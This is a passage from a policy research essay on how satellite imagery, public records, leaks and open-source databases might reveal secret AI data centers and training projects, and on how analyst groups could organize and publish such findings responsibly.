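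| Many small sites | Minor work at each | Each resembles an ordinary business | Small loads to many places | More people in total |

A converted factory may leave the fewest clues from above. Comparing older and newer images might reveal added cooling equipment, but factories also add chillers for other reasons. An underground site is most exposed during excavation, as Natanz was, but analysts would have no excavation to observe if the project used an existing cavity.

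Existing underwater data centers are small. Microsoft kept 864 servers, which drew 240 kilowatts, on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. A partly submerged Chinese facility near Shanghai was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Teague and colleagues calculate that an underwater data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would need 75 to 100 two-megawatt capsules, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares.

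Such a cluster would be hard to spot once it was running. In most coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Its transformers would hum, but so do those on ships and wind farms, and a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear them. That usually means placing the device inside the country's territorial waters, which a think tank can't do.

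Building it would be much more visible. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships in the world, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay the necessary power cables. Analysts could follow these ships by their position signals and by radar satellite, though position signals from Chinese waters have been scarce since 2021.

Repairs would be another problem for the owner. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption every half hour. Software can handle some of these, but others need a technician to replug or clean a cable. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised factory than an underwater site. They analyzed only the underwater site in detail, so this ranking is plausible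 but untested.

### Many small sites

Developers usually train a large model in one data center or a few, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Distributed training reduces this traffic. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their changes only occasionally. Import AI (2025) describes a newer version that sends the changes in portions instead of all at once, which lowers the peak load on the connection.

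Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Together, the sites would have as many chips as the leading data centers of 2024, but each would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Clymer's test provides little evidence about whether his software could find sites of that size, because the largest site it missed was 3.2 megawatts and all those it found were over 10.

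Researchers have only partly tested distributed training. The company Prime Intellect used it to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Google has trained much bigger models across several data centers, but it used its own fast network and very large clusters at each site. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that 20 small sites with ordinary connections can train a leading model. Scher and Thiergart think a state could accept the inefficiency. They use 30 percent extra cost as an illustration, but they did not measure it.

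Splitting up the project also creates risks for its owner. Twenty sites need twenty sets of builders and technicians, and a leak at one could lead investigators to the others.

### Who is using the computers?

If analysts find an unexplained data center, the documents may describe it misleadingly, even when nobody intends to deceive. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* notes that American filings may call a data center a "technology campus" or "advanced manufacturing", terms that also cover many other projects. The size of the planned substation is a better guide than the project's name.

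Knowing who owns a data center still doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may leave the group "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use", 404 Media reported. Customers rent computers remotely, so a military laboratory could use a civilian cloud company's site without any visible sign. Outsiders learned from an announcement, not from images, that Anthropic was taking over xAI's first Memphis site.

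A site's purpose may also change after analysts identify it. An accurate finding that a commercial cloud company opened a data center in 2025 is weak evidence about who is using it in 2027.

### What are the computers training?

Some AI systems are narrow tools that do one job, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shape of a protein. A general autonomous agent can pursue many kinds of goals with little supervision, for example by writing software or running experiments. Agreements to limit AI would mostly target general systems.

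Outsiders have no reliable way to tell which kind of training a data center is running. Both kinds consist largely of the same arithmetic on the same chips and need the same power and cooling. They differ in the data, the software and how developers score the model's answers. The heavy traffic between chips stays on the building's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even an eavesdropper on the outside line would see only occasional transfers.

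Inspectors with meters inside the building would also have trouble telling what a project was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI work, suggests that measurements such as power draw might help distinguish training a model from running one, but would be too coarse to show which kind of model it was. To learn that, inspectors would need secure records from the chips, or access to the data and code.

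The amount of computing a company uses offers a small clue to its purpose. Baker and colleagues note that an AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. But analysts who doubted that explanation still wouldn't know the real use, and a cluster may do several jobs in the same week.

Analysts would have to rely on documents and behavior, both of which can mislead. A laboratory that advertises for people to build practice tasks for software agents is probably working on agents, but it may only be making a customer-service program, and a secret project could recruit privately. Tenders sometimes name the intended use, but buyers copy wording from earlier tenders and like to sound ambitious. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal for combining scattered records to find undeclared data centers, mentions a tool for searching Ukraine's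 procurement site to estimate how much computing power the country has. Such a search could help establish capacity but would seldom reveal how the buyers used it.

Research papers show what a group knew when it wrote them. If a productive team suddenly stops publishing, it may have joined a secret program, or its employer may have become more protective of trade secrets.

A released product is better evidence, because anyone can test whether it acts as a general agent. Testing still doesn't establish where the developer trained the product or whether it was built on somebody else's model. A secret project may also release nothing, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could use a system only internally, for instance to do more AI research, so outsiders would notice no effects until late.

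### Why secrecy might fail

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who built the data centers and supplied the parts. Disguising a site can involve even more people. An underwater data center, for example, would probably need help from one of the few companies that have built them.

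The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know about a project. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak within two years would be about 86 percent. With 100 people, it would be 18 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Loyalty, fear and surveillance would all lower each person's chance of talking, and because they would affect everyone at once, the chances would not be independent.

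Security measures could also attract attention. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a government AI program might keep its models in purpose-built, "fortress-like" data centers. A fortified site with 100 megawatts of cooling would be relatively easy to find in satellite images.

The usual historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know its purpose. The public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but Soviet spies had been inside the project for years by then. Days after the bombing, the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and a checklist of problems to solve.

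Similarly, American intelligence watched the building at Kangson for more than a decade before its name became public. In both cases, another government found out long before the public did. This supports the view that big secrets leak, but is much less encouraging for analysts who depend on public information. Commercial satellites would have shown the Manhattan Project's enormous factories, but not necessarily their purpose.

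These examples are also a biased sample, because nobody can count the secret projects that are still secret.

Building a data center takes long enough for analysts to notice, but a training run on existing computers may last only a few months. If a source revealed the run two years later, the information would be useful to historians but might come too late for anyone to act on it.

### Why secrecy might succeed

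The best argument that a project could stay hidden is that a given level of AI ability requires less and less hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut the computing required by about a factor of three each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. At that rate, a project that needs 130 megawatts today would need 10 megawatts in about 20 months, if it had the latest chips and methods.

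A government running a secret project might prefer to use chips it already controls, because new purchases leave records. Only better methods would then lower the project's power use, and the same reduction would take about 28 months. Its power use could still fall below 10 megawatts within a few years.

Researchers have measured these trends in past models, so they are among the better-tested premises on either side. It is less certain that the trends will continue, and unclear whether they would help a secret project catch up, because everyone else would benefit too. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e, 25 times the capacity of a hidden site with 100,000.

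Detection therefore depends largely on what a secret project has to achieve. A project that must match the leading companies to be dangerous probably needs a huge amount of computing. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the AI Futures Project's plan, say that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a country hiding 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that governments deliberately slow the improvement of AI methods.

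The outlook is worse if some fixed level of AI ability is dangerous. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the monitoring scheme would stop working once a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous system. Two commenters on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disagreed about how likely this is, and neither could point to a direct test. One expected researchers to discover a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. The other replied that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large scale, which would leave a small secret project with little to gain.

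Baker and colleagues expect that AI could in future take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer employees to leak, although people would still have to build and maintain the data center. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a company whose AI systems do its AI research and become extremely powerful within months, and finds it at least plausible that the company would hide this. It also lists reasons the secret might get out, including employee leaks, foreign spies and the possible need to train on customers' use of the latest model. Satellites would add almost nothing in this case, because outsiders would already know where the company's data centers were.

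The premise that states can control records has the most direct support. China has restricted foreigners' access to company registers, academic databases and ship-tracking signals. Governments have also kept weapons sites out of public view for years. No government is publicly known to have hidden a large AI cluster, but this is weak evidence that none has, since a successfully hidden cluster would not be publicly known either.

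Nobody seems to have tried a blind search for ordinary data centers either. An electric utility knows every customer in its area that draws more than 10 megawatts. Analysts could search images of the area without seeing the customer list, name the sites they believed were data centers, and then compare their picks with the list. This would measure missed sites and false alarms, at least for data centers whose owners weren't hiding them.

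## What could these groups add to state intelligence on AI?

A government looking for data centers in its own territory can order the electric utility to hand over its customer list instead of guessing from images of rooftops. In a rival's territory, its spies can try to steal the list. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list stolen grid data among five national technical means. The table shows those five methods, how Wasil, Reed and colleagues think a project could evade each one, and what outsiders can do.

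| Method | What a state can do | What outsiders can do | How a project might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Use its own satellites and aircraft, including infrared sensors | Buy commercial images, when companies will sell them | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Offer rewards and legal protection | Publish a leak, with little protection for the source | Keep the staff small and secretive |
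| Energy monitoring | Demand utility records or steal grid data | Look for substations, permits and cooling equipment | Mask the power use; build inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Search its own complete records | Buy shipment records for some countries | Use old or locally made chips |
| Financial intelligence | Require banks to report suspicious payments | Search company registers and the occasional loan filing | Pay through shell companies |

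Governments can offer whistleblowers rewards and protection that a think tank can't match. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that governments could also promise asylum to people who report secret AI projects and to their families.

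Outside analysts also lack a government's legal powers, and those who study trade usually see only the customs entry for a shipment. The FBI had read Dandong Hongxiang's emails before C4ADS published its study of the company. Under a program called Blue Lantern, the US State Department checks buyers of American defense technology before it grants a license, before the goods ship and after they arrive.

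States' advantage over these groups is probably greatest in learning what the computers are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that even spies and hackers could reliably learn the details of all the computing in a rival's data centers. But spies and hackers would sometimes learn a great deal about that computing, which no one could do from commercial satellite images.

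### What governments can't easily do for themselves

A state that catches a rival cheating may be unable to prove it in public, because showing the evidence can reveal how the state got it. The state may then lose an informant or its access to a computer network. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. Sharing a commercial satellite image doesn't carry this risk. Good Authority suggests that Washington may have kept quiet about China's silo fields to protect its sources, and that Strategic Command could safely confirm them once outsiders had published their findings. Similarly, a government could point to a public image of an undeclared data center without revealing that an engineer had told it where to look.

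An official who can't declassify the evidence for an accusation may be tempted to give a think tank a place name and let it buy the satellite image. The finding then looks like independent confirmation, although the same government made the accusation and supplied the tip. Groups should disclose that an official tipped them off, even when they can't name the official, and preferably in the main text rather than a footnote.

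Published evidence is most valuable to countries that have no spy satellites. Without it, most members of a large AI agreement would have to take an American or Chinese accusation on trust. Baker and colleagues point out that international inspectors would likewise lack the major states' intelligence unless those states chose to share it. A small country that doubts a think tank's claim can buy an archive image of the same coordinates for a few hundred dollars and hire its own analyst.

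Outsiders can also check what their own government says. In 1962 only governments had pictures of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the Kennedy administration kept the crisis secret in its early days, during a midterm election campaign. An administration that wanted money for a military AI program would have a motive to exaggerate a rival's computing capacity. Public estimates of that capacity would make a large exaggeration harder to maintain, at least for sites with visible cooling equipment.

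Intelligence agencies ignore some subjects they have little reason to study, such as the number of gas turbines in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that US state governments and civil society groups compare images with permits and environmental claims. Agencies may well have better counts of the world's data centers than Epoch AI does, but researchers can use only published figures. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, relied on Epoch AI's data about who owns AI chips.

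It is much less clear that outsiders tell the major intelligence agencies anything new. Their publications have mostly informed people outside those agencies. American officials said they already knew about the silo fields, and they were at least paying attention to Natanz before the pictures came out. Bloomberg's Megaspeed figures may be an exception, because the US government blacklisted the company about a year later, but officials haven't said what they knew at the time.

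### What AI verification proposals say about open sources

Researchers have written several detailed plans for checking compliance with a future AI agreement. Most treat public information as something for governments or inspectors to use. Wasil and colleagues mention that Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group, used commercial images to show new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. They cite this as a precedent for remote sensing but don't propose a role for such groups.

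Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers list satellite images and open-source information separately, among 15 supplementary methods they consider too limited or too easy to evade. These two sources would mainly help identify suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. They could also make a whistleblower more likely, because hiding a site from satellites takes more people.

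Harack and colleagues also give satellites a supporting role. Images show the rough scale of a data center, so they can help reveal whether a country has left a site off its list of data centers, but they can't show whether the computers are being used within the rules. Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, countries verified their nuclear arms agreements entirely through their own intelligence gathering. That worked fairly well for limits on large missile launchers, but it would work badly for a rule about which calculations a chip may perform.

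Their assessment depends partly on a deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will work with almost no loss of efficiency. If that assumption is wrong, satellite images would be more useful, because a state that paid for one enormous data center would probably be planning to train an enormous model, and anyone with a picture of the site could infer this.

Scher considers how to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the computing capacity of eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But some researchers might break the rules openly, for instance by publishing banned work because they objected to the ban. Scher thinks open-source monitoring might be effective against them. Because anyone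 can read published papers, outsiders may be nearly as well placed as an intelligence agency to do this monitoring.

The Federation of American Scientists is somewhat more positive about satellite images and calls them "one complementary layer" for checking commitments under a future agreement. It advises international organizations to consider using them, as the IAEA already does.

None of these proposals gives nongovernmental analysts a formal role. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found that six include satellite surveillance, but their table of detection methods has no entry for outside groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes inspectors, chip tracking and whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues want states to make room for academics and civil society to discuss verification, which would let these groups help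 design the system but not help run it.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 that members will not interfere with one another's national technical means. This would protect a Chinese or American spy satellite, but it would apparently not help a think tank whose image supplier stopped selling pictures at a government's request, as Planet did in 2026.

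Open sources are fairly called "supplementary" for catching a determined government. But outsiders can use images and public records now, without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues say that the hardware layers need substantial research before countries can depend on them, and inspections need an agreement. In the years before an agreement, and perhaps during negotiations, images and public records may be most of the evidence that the public can examine.

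### How the IAEA uses open sources

The IAEA routinely uses open-source analysis, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). About once a year, the agency evaluates each country's nuclear program by comparing the country's declarations, inspectors' findings, and other information, including public sources and anything other countries choose to report.

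The agency built a database for public information, called the Open Source Information System. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear materials and technology, and collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. New items arrive twice a day. The system tags each with the country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production, and an AI model predicts how important it is.

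An analyst then has to confirm or discard each item and correct any wrong tags. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this review. The agency also has a satellite imagery team and uses images to check declarations and plan inspections. A suspicious article gives the analyst a reason to ask a question or look at a site, but it doesn't count as a violation.

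The IAEA treats open sources as supplementary, even with this system. It has also depended on member states for some of its evidence, including satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment. The method is much weaker where one of the other streams of information is missing, as in North Korea, where the IAEA has no inspectors.

Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures and computer hardware shipping data, and tag them by country, company, model and hardware type. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to giving civil society an independent role, because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any government or AI company. They would need funding, however, and the coverage would be incomplete.

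Krawec rates the database as highly feasible but gives detailed lists of the hardware in each data center a low rating, because only an international body with legal powers could demand them. The ratings measure how easily somebody could set up each tool, not how much it would reveal. The IAEA's database is useful largely because analysts can compare a news report with a country's declaration. An AI version would have no mandatory declarations to compare reports with, so at first it would be closer to a very good archive than a verification system.

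Even an archive would be useful while China is closing its records. Choosing the keywords would be harder than for nuclear technology, because thousands of companies announce AI projects every week, whereas few have an innocent reason to discuss uranium hexafluoride.

### Three ways to organize the work

A group might report that a 75-megawatt building in a remote province is a secret AI data center when it is really a cryptocurrency mine. The consequences would depend on how the group's work reaches governments.

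At present, these groups mostly publish independently, and readers and rival analysts check their claims afterward only if they are interested. Grants, subscriptions or newsroom budgets fund the work. When an accused government denies a report, its denial is hard to distinguish from one a guilty government would make. Nobody has a duty to visit the building in question or to publicize a correction.

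Independent publication also rewards speed. *The Economics and Game Theory of OSINT Frontline Photography* (2025), a study of people who post open-source material from the war in Ukraine, describes a system driven by attention, in which they have incentives to publish too early. But no committee can block independent analysts from publishing an unwelcome finding, and their mistakes don't commit any government to act.

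A standing consortium could catch more errors before publication. Its members would agree to publish coordinates and image dates, use the same words for the same levels of confidence, and disclose their funding and any official tips. A second team, preferably with different expertise, would review each major claim. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement between governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has countries send experts to evaluate one another.

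The consortium could also test its members. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a project that makes artificial satellite images of invented industrial sites. The researchers can choose the season, the resolution, how often the satellite passes, and whether the imaginary country is obeying an agreement. If analysts studied such images without knowing the answers, the consortium could measure how many sites they missed and how many they wrongly flagged. Invented sites may be easier or harder to interpret than real ones, so the consortium would need to check the results against a few real locations.

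Several foundations, and perhaps governments on different sides, would have to share the cost so that no single funder could decide what the members studied. In the example, a reviewer who knew the cryptocurrency business might recognize the mine. If the reviewers missed it too, the mistake would do more damage than one group's would, because readers would trust the consortium more and every member would lose credibility. Review would help less if all the members used the same data, as the three estimates of chip smuggling largely did.

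The remaining option is a formal channel to an inspectorate, which countries would first have to agree to create. Inspectors would compare each submission with the declarations of the country concerned, ask that country for an explanation, and visit the site if the answer was unconvincing. Member countries would pay the inspectors, but outside groups would still have to raise their own money, because an inspectorate that paid for tips would probably get a lot of bad ones.

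A false alarm would do the least public harm under this arrangement, because inspectors would find the mining machines and could close the case privately. Harack and colleagues think an inspector visiting a data center would learn little beyond its layout and equipment, so a mistaken visit should harm the host much less than a visit to a missile base would. This wouldn't be true if the building also contained military equipment, which they advise governments to keep separate.

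But countries might not allow the visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one. If governments hesitate to act on their own intelligence, they may be even less willing to let inspectors act on a think tank's. Inspectors could also ignore a good tip if it reached them confidentially. To prevent that, the rules could let a group publish if the inspectorate had not responded within a set time, such as 60 days.

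The most useful next step seems to be a consortium that tests its members, because it wouldn't need a treaty and would produce the error rates the field lacks. Nobody appears to have set one up for AI. If governments later created an inspectorate, those error rates would help it decide whose tips to take seriously.

### The risks of publishing

Publishing an analysis can warn its target. A builder who reads how analysts recognized one data center may enclose the cooling fans on the next, and an official may delete the contracts that revealed a shipment of chips. The risk is greater for records than for buildings, since a builder can't move a 100-megawatt data center after analysts report it. Analysts who rely on records should therefore finish searching before they publish. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of official verification methods secret and opening others to public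 scrutiny. Outside groups could do the same with their search techniques, as long as they published the evidence for each claim.

Good Authority argues that some governments may also give up covert operations they expect outsiders to discover. It also reports speculation that China wanted analysts to find its missile silos. A government that wanted to look stronger than it was could similarly build a data center with rows of fans and few chips, which would easily fool outside estimates based on cooling.

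Publishing could also reveal what governments know. An analyst who has used only public evidence can't leak a state secret, so the danger comes from official tips and from how officials respond to published findings. If a spokesperson confirms one discovery and refuses to comment on another, a rival may learn which sites the agency has missed. Governments can reduce this risk by giving the same answer about every discovery.

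A discovery might even provoke a crisis, because public pressure can push leaders toward confrontation. Good Authority suggests that this may have been another reason Washington stayed silent about the silos. The risk could be greater with AI. If people believed a rival had a large secret project, their government might abandon safety limits to catch up, even if the report was false. But secrecy leaves the same decision to a few officials who may also be wrong and whose evidence nobody else can check. Before publishing a claim this serious, a group should at least get an outside review and ask the accused government for an explanation, even if a competitor might publish sooner.

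The danger of helping attackers is best documented in war. In October 2022 a Russian soldier's social media post revealed his exact position, and Ukrainian intelligence used it to target his unit shortly afterward. Volunteers who worked out where other pictures were taken have also contributed to deaths at the front. Fresh locations were valuable in these cases because the targets could move. Any government able to bomb a data center can probably find it already, since the site is fixed. Public directories list many data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists published the coordinates of about a dozen.

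Saboteurs without satellites might learn more from a labeled picture of a site's power supply than from its address. Epoch AI labels generators and cooling equipment so that readers can check its estimates, which puts openness in conflict with safety. A group could publish the number of machines and show the detailed labels only to reviewers. Revealing a secret military AI site during a war would be much harder to justify, since the report might lead directly to an attack.

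The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders watch open societies more closely than closed ones. Epoch AI's hub, for example, covers the United States best. A reader who compared its national totals might conclude that China has far less computing power than it does. In negotiations, American sites would face constant public checking, while the other side's would go mostly unexamined.

Satellites can correct part of this imbalance, because they can photograph both countries. The Federation of American Scientists thinks images are particularly useful for less transparent countries, such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Images can't replace the missing documents, though, so analysts should publish their findings with an estimate of how much they have probably missed in each country. Readers would then see that a low count from a country that hides its records has a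 very wide margin of error.
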